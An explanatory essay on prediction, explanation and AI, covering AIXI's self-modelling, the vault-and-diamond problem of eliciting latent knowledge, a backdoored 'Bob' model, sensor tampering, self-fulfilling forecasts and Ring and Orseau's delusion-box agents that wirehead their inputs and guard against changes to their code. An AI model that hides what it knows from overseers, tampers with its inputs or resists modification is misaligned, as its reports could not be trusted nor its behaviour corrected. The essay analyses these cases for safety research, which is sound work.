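The second program can also affect the choice between theories. A sun-centred theory describes the planets more simply than an earth-centred one, but it needs extra code to convert the planets' positions into directions seen from a moving earth. If both theories fit equally well, Hutter prefers the sun-centred one only if it saves more bits in describing the planets than the extra code adds.

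### Parts of the world that the agent never sees

Solomonoff's formula counts each program as a whole, and nothing marks where the simulated world ends and the observer begins. One might therefore expect the shortest program to leave out whatever the observer never sees, such as the contents of a closed cupboard.

But a program's length depends on how much code it has, not on how much it simulates. If the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe already produce the contents of the cupboard, leaving them out would take extra code. The shortest program may therefore simulate a great deal that never affects the agent's inputs.

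This assumes that the shortest program simulates a world from its basic laws, but it might not. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers the hypothesis that the earth is in a zoo. A program could use this hypothesis by reasoning abstractly about how probable such a zoo is, without simulating the universe around it. That may take little code and computation. Such a program would describe the world as a textbook does, and might contain no simulated molecules.

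Hutter is not a firm realist, since he treats the string of bits as the only observation and calls everything people construct from it pure "imagination". *Law without law* (2017) goes further and starts from the probability of an observer's next state given the current one, without assuming a world. It motivates this partly with cosmological theories in which the universe contains many copies of every observer. In such a universe, an observer with a complete description of the world would still not know what to expect next.

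Hutter's construction shows that a program for predicting inputs can contain a model of a world, and that locating the observer in that world need not take many bits. It doesn't show that the best program for predicting inputs must contain a world model.

### Can the agent find itself in the world?

If the program does contain a world, the agent's own computer should be in it. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that AIXI can't represent this properly. He calls Solomonoff induction "Cartesian", after Descartes, who thought the mind was separate from matter. AIXI's hypotheses describe how its inputs depend on its actions, but they treat those actions as coming from outside the world. A real agent's actions come from a physical machine that could be damaged or improved.

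In Bensinger's example, AIXI controls a robot and drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. It can predict how the anvil will fall and what the camera will show until it lands. But it also predicts further inputs after the anvil lands, because a program that prints the past inputs and then stops needs extra code for stopping, and the past inputs provide no evidence for that program over one that continues.

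An anonymous specialist on AIXI replied that there is no real difference between receiving no more inputs and receiving "black" forever with a fixed reward, and AIXI does consider that possibility. An agent that hasn't yet learned that anvils are dangerous may drop one on itself, but so may a child, and trainers could use low rewards to teach AIXI to avoid danger. AIXI can also learn, as a fact about its environment, that someone has rewired the robot it controls so that the command for the left arm moves the right one. The specialist conceded that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but doubted that any agent can.

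Solomonoff's original formula leaves some probability for programs that stop printing. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step. They prove that the agent acts as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards are between 0 and 1, but will seek death if they are all negative, because 0 is then the highest reward it can get.

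AIXI can therefore represent its death, but Martin and colleagues also prove that, as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk of death falls towards zero, whatever the true risk is. Suppose one hypothesis gives a 1% chance of dying at each step, and another gives no chance but is otherwise the same. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds in favour of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.99, so after 1,000 steps they are about 23,000 times smaller. Only the agent's death could reverse this, and the agent can't learn after it dies.

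This needn't make AIXI reckless. According to Martin and colleagues, it may still assign a high probability to dying if it takes an action it has never taken before, such as dropping the anvil.

Bensinger's deeper complaint was about AIXI's self-knowledge. A reader's comment on *The Problem with AIXI* points out that if the better method Bensinger wants is a computer program, it is already among AIXI's hypotheses. This is true, and one of those hypotheses surely simulates a robot with a computer in its head. But AIXI still assumes that its actions will follow its chosen policy, whatever happens to that computer. Also, none of its hypotheses can model AIXI exactly, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that, for the same reason, an environment containing a second AIXI isn't among AIXI's hypotheses.

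Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept the label "Cartesian" for AIXI, which they compare to someone playing a video game who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. They analyse the most obvious repair, an agent that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it has to explain. For some sequences of actions, this agent fails to learn that its environment repeats them, just as Solomonoff's original formula can fail on a sensor that sends every reading twice. Here too, rescaling the probabilities solves the problem if the environment is deterministic.

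Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose the harmful sequences itself. They think more highly of a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, whose hypotheses can include agents like itself. This version still needs unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would reason about improving its own hardware.

### The camera and the vault

A forecaster that takes no actions doesn't need a model of itself, but predicting its inputs can still differ from predicting the outside world. If its inputs come from a camera, it is scored on predicting what the camera will show, while people usually care about what is in the room. What the camera shows no longer matches the room when the camera fails or somebody tampers with it. An agent that learns the pattern of a sensor's faults will predict the faulty readings correctly and get a perfect score for them.

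A 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge" by the non-profit Alignment Research Center examines this question. It imagines a vault that contains a diamond, and a network that predicts what a camera in the vault will show after any planned series of actions. If a plan would let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the correct prediction is an image of a diamond. The network may have to compute what the thief would do to make that prediction, so its activations may contain the information that the diamond is gone. But someone who judges the plan by the predicted image would approve it.

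People would therefore like to find out from the network whether the diamond is still there. They could train a second network, called a reporter, to answer such questions from the predictor's activations, using examples where they know the answer. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. One, a translator, outputs what the predictor's activations represent about the diamond. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Their outputs match on every example that people can label correctly, but in the thief's case the translator outputs that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator outputs that it is there.

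More examples of the same kind won't help, because nobody can label the cases in which the reporters disagree. The report considered ways to make training favour the translator, such as penalising long or slow reporters, but for each it described a conceivable situation in which training would still produce a human simulator.

Later experiments have mostly tried to read the truth directly from a language model's activations. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a quantity in the activations that behaves like a probability of truth, so that the values for a statement and its negation add up to 1. They did this without using labels for which statements were true, and on average the method's answers were somewhat more accurate than the models' own. But researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that many other features meet the same condition. When a text included a character's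 opinion, the method could detect the opinion instead of the truth.

In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues had more success with models they had trained to answer wrongly whenever the question contained the name Bob. Simple probes trained on questions without Bob could usually recover the right answer from the middle layers, even when the model gave the wrong one. That year, Redwood Research published tests closer to the vault, in which something may have tampered with several measurements of the same outcome. Its methods detected the tampering better than simple alternatives on most of the tests, but not perfectly.

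The experiment with Bob is encouraging because it shows that correct information can remain inside a model that gives wrong answers. But the researchers knew the right answers, while the Alignment Research Center was worried about a predictor with information that people cannot check.

### Separating what is true from what someone said

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training data that separates facts about the world from records of what people said. A language model learns to predict what people write, including falsehoods. The proposed system would instead predict whether statements are true. Before training, software would rewrite every source as a set of statements and mark each one as a fact or a communication act, which states only that someone said something. Most text would become communication acts. The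 fact label would be reserved for direct measurements, computed results and proofs.

For example, the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would record that the Society made this claim. Whether the claim is true would be a separate, unobserved variable. The predictor should give the claim a very low probability of being true because it conflicts with most of the other data.

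A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved variables that might help explain an observation. When the observation is that someone claimed x, the Explainer must propose "x is true" as one of these variables. The predictor gives each variable a probability. Training adjusts these probabilities according to how well they help account for the data, so the predictor is trained to judge whether claims are true even where nobody has recorded the answer. To answer a question, the system can draw several sets of these variables and average the resulting forecasts.

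Bengio and colleagues expect variables of this kind to survive training because one fact can explain many claims. Suppose five newspapers report that it rained in Montreal. A predictor that gives each report a separate probability of 0.5 has a total log loss of 5 bits. Another predictor gives rain a probability of 0.5, and gives each paper a 0.9 probability of reporting rain if it rained and 0.1 if it didn't. Its joint probability for the five reports is 0.295, so its loss is only 1.76 bits. Given the reports, its probability that it rained is almost 1.

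The five articles reporting rain in Montreal favour a common cause, but they don't show that the cause was rain. The calculation would be exactly the same if the unobserved variable were a news agency's report that the papers copied. The reply in the paper is that each factual variable has to fit a large network of evidence, including measurements, translations, contradictions and other people's claims, and that a variable with the wrong meaning will fit some of it badly. A rain gauge in Montreal would help to distinguish the rain from the agency's report. It would help much less to rule out a variable that means "what a careful person would believe after seeing all the evidence", which is more or less the human simulator again, because that variable fits almost all of the same evidence.

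The camera in the vault is also a harder case than the newspapers, because the rule that forces the Explainer to propose "x is true" covers only claims that someone made, and a camera image would count as a direct measurement. The Explainer would have to propose on its own that there is a photograph in front of the lens. It might well do so if the data contained other signs of a theft.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Some of what the network has learned may be impossible to put into words, in which case the Explainer could never propose it. They also haven't built the system. They specify what the software that sorts facts from claims must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and they haven't tested their assumption that factual variables will be favored. Even if the system works, the predictor's target would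 be the most reasonable probabilities given its prior and data, which may be wrong.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Bengio and colleagues call their predictor disinterested because its training never uses the consequences of releasing its forecasts. This matters when a forecast can affect the event it predicts. Suppose depositors read a forecast of the chance that their bank will fail. If the forecast is 30%, they stay calm and the chance is 30%, but if it is 98%, they panic and withdraw their money, which makes the chance 98%.

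Both forecasts are correct, but the average log loss is 0.88 bits for the 30% forecast and only 0.14 bits for the 98% forecast. If engineers kept whichever version of a predictor had the lowest loss after its forecasts were published, they would tend to keep one that causes banks to fail.

Under the proposal, a predictor learns only from a fixed set of past data. A new round of training can include later events, but only as ordinary observations. The predictor can still estimate what would happen if someone published a certain forecast. A separate program then chooses among the forecasts that would turn out correct, using criteria that people can inspect, such as safety.

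### The delusion box

An agent that acts can make its inputs predictable by changing them directly. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes several agents modelled on AIXI that have access to an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At first the box passes every input through unchanged, but at each step the agent can send it a program that rewrites the next input.

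One of the agents receives 1 point for every input it predicts correctly and chooses its actions to get as many points as possible. Suppose it can predict 90% of the inputs from the world. Over the next 1,000 steps, it would expect 900 points without the box, but it can get all 1,000 by programming the box to output only zeros. The agent must learn that the box exists before using it, but this takes fewer mistakes than learning how the rest of the world works. Ring and Orseau therefore expect the agent to start using the box while it is still ignorant about almost everything else.

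A reward-seeking agent also uses the box, to set its reward to the maximum, but it can leave the rest of its input alone and continue to observe the world. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace any input it might fail to predict, so it stops observing the world.

Ring and Orseau then let the world change the agent's code. The prediction-seeking agent now has a reason to protect itself, because a damaged version might stop using the box and make mistakes again. But it has to look at the world to notice a threat, and it may mispredict what it sees.

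These results are informal arguments rather than theorems, and they don't affect the agent in the forecasting game, since its forecasts don't change its inputs. The argument is still convincing for an agent that can choose its inputs. If such an agent aims only at correct predictions, it does better with inputs that are easy to predict, and learning what the world is like is useful only for making correct predictions.

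### The dark room

Critics have made a similar objection to the neuroscience theory, held by Karl Friston and others, that brains work to minimise surprise, in roughly the sense of log loss. They argue that if this were true, people would look for a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise them, whereas in fact people go to parties and read detective novels.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and that evolution has given people expectations that a dark room would violate. A person's brain expects food, company and a blood sugar level within a certain range. After a day in the dark, the signals from an empty stomach would be very surprising. On this view, an animal that evolved in caves may well prefer a dark room, because it expects one.

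This answers the objection but weakens the theory as an explanation. With this change, the theory is that people eat because they expect to eat, and go to parties because they expect company. Someone who can add an expectation for every preference can make the theory fit any behaviour, and most of the explanation then comes from the preferences.

Another reply is that brains also act to reduce their uncertainty about the world, so that they meet fewer surprises later. A person might explore a new town for this reason, even though the first walk is full of surprises. This explanation works as long as the person will have to live in the town. If an agent can stay safely in the dark room forever, it has no later surprises to avoid, and exploration has to be valuable for another reason.

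Neither reply applies to a prediction-seeking agent with a delusion box. Evolution hasn't given it any expectations about food or company, and Solomonoff's prior favours simple input streams over complicated ones. If the box will always work, the agent also doesn't have to prepare for later surprises.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

Of the learning agents that Ring and Orseau compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent had no reason to keep using the delusion box. This agent tries to rule out hypotheses with as much total weight as possible, so it looks for inputs that its hypotheses predict differently. If it programs the box to output zeros, every hypothesis that includes the box predicts zeros, and the agent learns nothing. It learns more by leaving the box alone and observing the world.

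The original version of this agent could spend its time watching the static on an untuned television. Its hypotheses are deterministic programs, and each random bit rules out about half of their remaining weight, however many random bits came before. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter corrected this in 2013 with an agent whose hypotheses give probabilities. It values an input by how much the input is likely to change the weights of those hypotheses.

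Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight. Both give the next bit of static a probability of 0.5, so watching the static leaves their weights unchanged and has no value. If one gives a probability of 0.9 that there is a cat behind a curtain and the other gives 0.1, looking behind the curtain is worth 0.53 bits on average. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that their agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which an agent that stays with its delusion box never learns to do.

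Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This seems doubtful, since such an agent has no reason to help anyone unless it learns something by doing so. The agent is much more plausible as a model of curiosity, though it still can't choose between hypotheses that predict the same inputs whatever it does, such as Newton's two solar systems. But in the vault example, where a forecaster gets a perfect score for predicting the photograph, a knowledge-seeking agent that suspected a theft would have a reason to walk round and look behind the photograph.

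## Does favouring explanatory hypotheses improve prediction or harm it?

An agent with several hypotheses about what happened in the vault might favour the one that best explains its camera images. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, give an example about Isaac Newton. In 1667 a Dutch fleet attacked the English on the river Medway, and people in Cambridge could hear the guns. Newton announced that the Dutch had won, because the sound was getting louder and so the guns must be coming closer. The English might have won and then turned their guns on their own headquarters in a mutiny, but a Dutch victory explained the sound better.

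Someone who strictly follows inference to the best explanation accepts whichever hypothesis explains the evidence best. This can go wrong when every known explanation is poor. In 1859, the best explanation astronomers had for Mercury's orbit was an unseen planet, which turned out not to exist. A safer version of the rule only requires more confidence in better explanations than in worse ones. Bayes' theorem often gives the same result, so the two conflict only if someone has more confidence in the best explanation than the theorem supports.

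### A bonus for the best explanation

Van Fraassen sketched a rule of this kind in 1989, and the philosopher Igor Douven later made it precise. Douven's rule is Bayes' theorem with a fixed bonus for the best explanation:

new probability = (old probability × probability given to the evidence + bonus) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all hypotheses

The bonus is zero for every other hypothesis. If it is zero for the best explanation too, the rule is just Bayes' theorem.

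Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, and the biased coin lands heads 80% of the time. The first toss lands heads. Multiplying each coin's prior probability by its chance of heads gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the biased one, so Bayes' theorem gives the biased coin a probability of 0.4 ÷ 0.65 = 0.615. The biased coin also explains the result better. If a rule adds a bonus of 0.1 to the better explanation's product, the biased coin's probability becomes 0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 0.667. After a second head, its probability is 0.719 under Bayes' theorem and 0.792 under the bonus rule.

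The biased coin counts as the better explanation here only because it made heads more probable. Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, applies the rule to coloured balls in an urn and judges explanations the same way. In such cases, the bonus rewards a hypothesis for making the evidence more probable, which updating by Bayes' theorem already does. The bonus does not depend on mechanisms, interventions or unification, which most philosophers have in mind when they talk about good explanations.

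### The bookmaker's argument

Van Fraassen objected that anyone who follows such a rule can be led into a sure loss. He had learned the argument from the philosopher David Lewis, who presented it in a seminar at Princeton in the 1970s. Suppose a woman uses the bonus rule on the two coins, and a bookmaker knows this. Before the toss, her own probabilities make these two trades fair:

- She sells the bookmaker a ticket for £61.54 that pays £100 if the coin is biased. If the toss lands tails, they cancel the sale.
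- She buys a ticket for £3.33 that pays £5.13 if the toss lands heads.

If the toss lands heads, her probability for the biased coin rises to 0.667. She now thinks £66.67 is a fair price for a ticket like the one she sold, so she buys one from the bookmaker. The payouts on the two £100 tickets cancel out, but she paid £5.13 more for the second than she received for the first. Her other ticket pays £5.13, which covers that loss, but it cost £3.33, so she loses £3.33 overall. If the toss lands tails, the sale is cancelled and she loses the same £3.33. A Bayesian would pay only £61.54 for a £100 ticket after seeing heads, so the bookmaker's plan wouldn't work.

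One of Douven's several replies is that the woman could look ahead and refuse the last trade. Pettigrew answers that her own probabilities give her a reason to accept it. Whatever she sold earlier, she thinks the last ticket is worth £66.67, so she expects to gain 67p by buying it from the bookmaker for £66.

Douven also showed that the agent could start with different probabilities, chosen so that Bayes' theorem gives the same results as the bonus rule. A bookmaker could then no longer guarantee her a loss. But to match the bonus rule after both heads and tails, while still giving the biased coin an 80% chance of heads, she would have to give the fair coin a 36% chance of heads. She can therefore avoid the sure loss only by disagreeing with the known chances. Pettigrew proves a similar result for his urn.

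A more persuasive reply is that few people ever meet a bookmaker who knows how they will change their minds, and that a rule that loses to such a bookmaker could still be worth using if it had enough other advantages. Douven and Schupbach add that losing bets is a practical failing, whereas the dispute is about what to believe.

### Speed and accuracy

Douven looked for such advantages in computer simulations, which Pettigrew describes. An urn contains ten balls, each violet or green, so there are eleven hypotheses about the number of violet ones. Two simulated agents start by giving each hypothesis the same probability, then watch the same 500 draws, with each ball going back into the urn. One agent updates its probabilities using Bayes' theorem, and the other uses the bonus rule. Douven ran 1,000 sequences of draws for every possible urn and recorded when each agent first gave the true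 hypothesis a probability above 0.9.

For every urn, this was most likely to happen at an earlier draw for the agent with the bonus, and that agent's probability for the truth also began to stay above 0.9 at an earlier draw. According to Douven and Schupbach, who describe a version with coins, the agent with the bonus is on average faster and almost always much faster. They suggest that a scientist who updates this way could publish sooner, and a stock trader could buy sooner.

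Pettigrew doubts that this measure of speed is worth much. He imagines an agent that ignores the first nine draws, becomes certain after the tenth that the urn has exactly the proportions it has seen, and never changes its mind. If this agent is ever right, it is right at the tenth draw, so it beats both of Douven's agents on this measure. But with five violet balls in the urn, ten draws include exactly five violet ones only 25% of the time, so the agent would be wrong forever in the other 75% of cases.

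Someone in a hurry can also act sooner without changing her beliefs. If publishing a true result gains one point and publishing a false one loses one, a Bayesian should publish as soon as her probability that the result is true passes 0.5. She looks slow if she waits until it reaches 0.9, but Bayes' theorem doesn't require that.

In another set of simulations, Douven measured accuracy after 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 draws using the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between each probability and the truth. At each point, for every urn, the agent with the bonus was more likely to be the more accurate of the two. But it won by small margins and lost by large ones, so the Bayesian agent was more accurate on average.

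One toss of the two coins is enough to show how this can happen.

| Coin and result | Share of cases | Probability of the true coin under Bayes | Under the bonus rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin, heads | 40% | 0.615 | 0.667 |
| Fair coin, tails | 25% | 0.714 | 0.778 |
| Fair coin, heads | 25% | 0.385 | 0.333 |
| Biased coin, tails | 10% | 0.286 | 0.222 |

The bonus rule does better than Bayes' theorem in the first two rows, which make up 65% of cases, but its average log loss is higher, at 0.938 bits compared with 0.927. It treats the toss as stronger evidence than it is. This reduces the loss when the toss points to the right coin, but increases it by more when the toss points to the wrong one. For the same reason, after one head the rule gives another head a probability of 0.70, although the next toss will land heads in only 68.5% of such cases.

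Douven thinks it can be reasonable to care about being more accurate most of the time. Pettigrew compares this to choosing a drug that is equally likely to help very slightly, help slightly or make the patient far worse. It would help two patients in three, but few doctors would prescribe it. He also cites a theorem that doesn't depend on averages. If someone combines starting probabilities with a rule other than Bayes' theorem, there are always other starting probabilities that, combined with Bayes' theorem, would be more accurate in total, whatever the truth turns out to be.

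The best argument for the bonus comes from simulations of groups. Douven and the philosopher Sylvia Wenmackers simulated agents that draw from urns with identical contents, update, and then average their probabilities with those of their neighbours. They concluded that the bonus rule was better in this setting on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Part of the reason may be that averaging can understate the combined evidence, and a rule that overstates evidence could partly correct the error. For example, if two people start at even odds and each sees separate evidence that favours a hypothesis by 4 to 1, both reach a probability of 0.8, and their average is also 0.8. Their combined evidence favours the hypothesis by 16 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.94.

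In *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, Douven (2020) accepts that Bayes' theorem is somewhat more accurate on average, but argues that the right balance between speed and accuracy depends on the situation. He sees it as an advantage that people can adjust the size of the bonus they give to explanatory hypotheses. However, an agent that trusts its starting probabilities and wants the lowest expected log loss should set the bonus to zero.

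### Explanation in priors and likelihoods

Many philosophers think Bayesians can favour good explanations without adding a bonus to their probabilities. Peter Lipton argued that people use explanatory considerations to work out the probabilities used in Bayes' theorem. Pettigrew gives an example from his childhood. He and his friend Robert passed an empty bathroom, saw one shadow go in and come out, and then saw a second shadow come out. Pettigrew thought they had missed Robert's mother going in, while Robert thought it was a ghost. Robert may have considered ghosts more probable to begin with (a difference in priors). Or he may have thought that a ghost, if there was one, would be quite likely to appear in this way (a difference in likelihoods, meaning how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis).

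Leah Henderson argued in 2014 that Bayesians often end up favouring better explanations without trying to. One of her cases is Copernicus's astronomy. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, always when they are opposite the sun. If the planets and the earth orbit the sun, the timing has to be this way, because the planets seem to reverse when the earth overtakes them. In Ptolemy's system, astronomers had to set each planet's circles to produce the same timing. If each planet's reversal was equally likely to fall in any of twelve equal parts of its cycle, Ptolemy's system gave the observed pattern a probability of 1 in 1,728. Copernicus's theory implies the pattern, so the observation favours it by a factor of 1,728 without any added preference for elegance.

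In a related 2020 proposal, Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo divided the support an explanation gets from several facts into how well it predicts each fact separately and how well it connects them, which they called co-explanation. For example, a common cause for the five newspaper reports of rain in Montreal doesn't predict any single report better, but it connects them by making them likely to agree. Conspiracy theories also connect many facts, so someone who overvalues connections and forgets how improbable these theories were to begin with will find them convincing.

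If an explanation is better because it gives the data a higher probability, then favouring it improves forecasts, and Bayes' theorem already favours it. Giving an explanation extra weight in the prior helps if the world tends to fit the explanations that people like, and otherwise does limited harm. For example, cutting the true hypothesis's prior weight to a thousandth raises the limit on the agent's regret by about 10 bits. That limit doesn't cover the bonus rule, because the proof of the limit assumes that the agent uses Bayes' theorem. When two hypotheses always give the same forecasts, favouring the better explanation over the other in the prior doesn't affect the forecasts.

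### Can a probability measure explanatory worth?

In *Simple refutation of the 'Bayesian' philosophy of science*, Deutsch objects to using probabilities to choose between theories. Suppose that science tries to increase some quantity, and that the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun has an amount q of it. If the quantity were a probability, the claim that fusion does not power the sun would have 1 − q. But that claim explains nothing, so it should have none.

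He gives two further examples. First, quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet together they provide a great deal of understanding. Second, anyone who expects better theories to replace today's best ones believes that today's are false. Yet today's theories contain our deepest knowledge of physics, and their negations, which would then be true, contain almost none.

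These examples show that probability doesn't measure how well a theory explains. A simpler example is "the coin is either fair or not", which has a probability of 1 and explains nothing. But a Bayesian can agree and use probability only to measure how likely a theory is to be true. A physicist could then look for theories that are both probable and explanatory. The Bayesian can also replace "relativity is true" with "relativity's predictions are nearly right for planets and light", which has a high probability and is compatible with a similar claim about quantum theory.

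Bradley (2017), in *Deutsch on the Epistemic Problem in Everettian Quantum Theory*, argues that Bayesians can solve any problem that Deutsch's approach can. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists reject theories when they find evidence against them. Bradley treats such rejection as the special case of Bayesian updating in which the evidence has zero probability under the theory. He thinks Bayesians can also adopt Deutsch's requirement that theories explain, but he doesn't work out how, and his claim is hard to check without a measure of explanatory worth.

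In an interview with Walker, Deutsch says he accepts Bayes' theorem but rejects the view that knowledge grows when people become more confident of true theories. He cites a proof by Popper and David Miller that evidence lowers the probability of the part of a theory that goes beyond that evidence. For example, the hypothesis that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads has a probability of 1/4, which rises to 1/2 if the first toss lands heads. Popper and Miller identify the part that goes beyond this evidence as "if the first toss is heads, so is the second", and its probability falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

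The calculation is correct, but evidence can still support a forecast. With the two coins, one head raises the probability of another from 0.65 to 0.685, even though the first head doesn't imply the second. The forecasting game requires only that evidence can make a claim about the future more probable in this way.

### When people try to explain

People seem to take explanations into account when they change their minds. In an experiment that Douven and Schupbach analysed, 26 people saw two urns of 40 balls each. One contained 30 black balls and 10 white, and the other 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter secretly chose an urn by tossing a coin and drew ten balls from it. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn explained the results so far and estimated the probability that it was the first urn.

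The correct Bayesian probabilities accounted for 83% of the variation in people's estimates. Adding their ratings of the explanations raised this to 90%. When Douven and Schupbach replaced the ratings with formulas for explanatory power, the best formula reached 86%. The ratings may not have caused the estimates. The same people gave both within moments of each other, and someone who felt sure for any reason might have given high numbers for both.

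Asking people to explain can also change what they learn. In a 2010 experiment by Joseph Jay Williams and Tania Lombrozo, people studied drawings of eight robots of two kinds. Body shape correctly indicated the kind for six of the robots, and foot shape did so for all eight. People who had to explain why each robot belonged to its kind were more likely to discover the foot-shape rule than people who only described the robots. The body-shape rule left two robots unexplained, which gave people who were explaining a reason to keep looking.

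Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder then tested what happens when a broad pattern has exceptions. In two experiments published in 2013, participants learned to sort vehicles into categories in one and people in the other. Those who had to explain the categories tended to look for a broad pattern, and this made their learning worse when the pattern didn't cover every case. If a pattern fits eight vehicles out of ten, for example, someone who insists on it will keep getting two wrong, when they could get all ten right by memorising each vehicle.

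Both results occur because looking for an explanation makes people favour patterns that cover many cases. This improves their predictions when such a pattern exists and harms them when it doesn't. Memorising worked in the second case only because the same vehicles kept coming back, and it would not have helped with a new one.

### A network that writes programs

Researchers have also built learning systems whose output is meant to be a theory. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network called the Neural Theorizer on pairs of observations, one taken before a change and one after. For each pair, the network has to find a short program that turns the first observation into the second.

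One part of the network builds the program step by step, comparing its current state with the target and picking a symbol from a small fixed set each time. The symbols mean nothing at first. A second part, which is the same for every pair, learns what each symbol does to the state. Training also pushes every intermediate state to look like a possible observation, so that a program can't reach the right answer through meaningless states.

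The test is whether a program the network finds for one pair also works on a new starting observation that has undergone the same hidden change. In one task, an object moves around a 10-by-10 grid in up to three steps during training and up to eight in testing. The comparison models compress the whole change into a single code instead of a series of steps. The table shows the results when training included only a third of the possible combinations of moves. A score of 1 is perfect.

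| Model | Reproduces the example, new combinations | Works on a new start, new combinations | Works on a new start, longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single discrete code | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Single continuous code | 0.431 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Single continuous code, refined by search | 0.726 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Neural Theorizer | 0.934 | 0.933 | 0.845 |
| Neural Theorizer with search | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.907 |

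The continuous codes could often reproduce the example because they stored information about its particular answer, which was useless for any other start. The discrete codes scored 0.983 on new starts for combinations seen in training, but failed completely on new combinations.

Another task used multiplication by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Explaining how 73 became 273,750, for example, requires finding six multiplications. After training on all the shorter combinations, the Neural Theorizer scored only 0.023 on these longer problems when given new starting numbers. When it could try 1,024 programs and choose the one that came up most often, it scored 0.707. It had apparently learned the four multiplications but wasn't good at choosing the right series of them.

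Baek and colleagues describe the network as favouring the shortest accurate program. During training, they multiply a program's error by a constant for every step, so a constant above 1 penalises length. In the grid task, a constant of 1.2 reduced the score for new combinations from 0.976 to 0.160, because the network used single symbols for series of moves. The settings that worked were 1.0, which doesn't penalise length, and 0.8, which favours longer programs. Without the training on intermediate states, every score fell to zero. Reusable steps and sensible intermediate states therefore seem to have mattered more than brevity.

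These results are good evidence that a model made of reusable parts can handle unseen changes, but weaker evidence that aiming at explanation is better than aiming at prediction. The Neural Theorizer also learns by reducing its error in reproducing an observation. None of the comparison models was an ordinary forecaster, since they all received the second observation before encoding the change. The tasks were artificial, with a few exact operations and no noise. Baek and colleagues caution that the learned steps need not correspond to real causes.

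### Mechanistic world models

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, want to organise learning systems around mechanisms from the start. They define a mechanism as a set of entities and the way they change. A system would predict by running its mechanisms, and explain by finding a small collection of them that accounts for as many observations as possible. This is close to Kitcher's unification account of explanation, with mechanisms in place of patterns of argument.

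Some researchers argue that we can't rely on training a predictor and looking for mechanisms in it afterwards. One of their examples is a network trained on orbits that didn't learn Newton's law. In biology, researchers have found features in protein models that match known binding sites, but networks trained on the gene activity of single cells seem to record which genes are active together rather than which genes control which. Those networks also did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a cell's genes.

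Posner and colleagues conclude that explanatory structure has to develop during training. The protein models are a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim, since they learned binding sites even though their training didn't aim at them. The gene networks support a weaker version, since they lacked the mechanism and made poor forecasts in just the cases where it should have helped. Researchers could test whether a system built around mechanisms would do better by training it and an ordinary predictor on the same cells, then comparing their forecasts for genes that nobody had disturbed in the training data.
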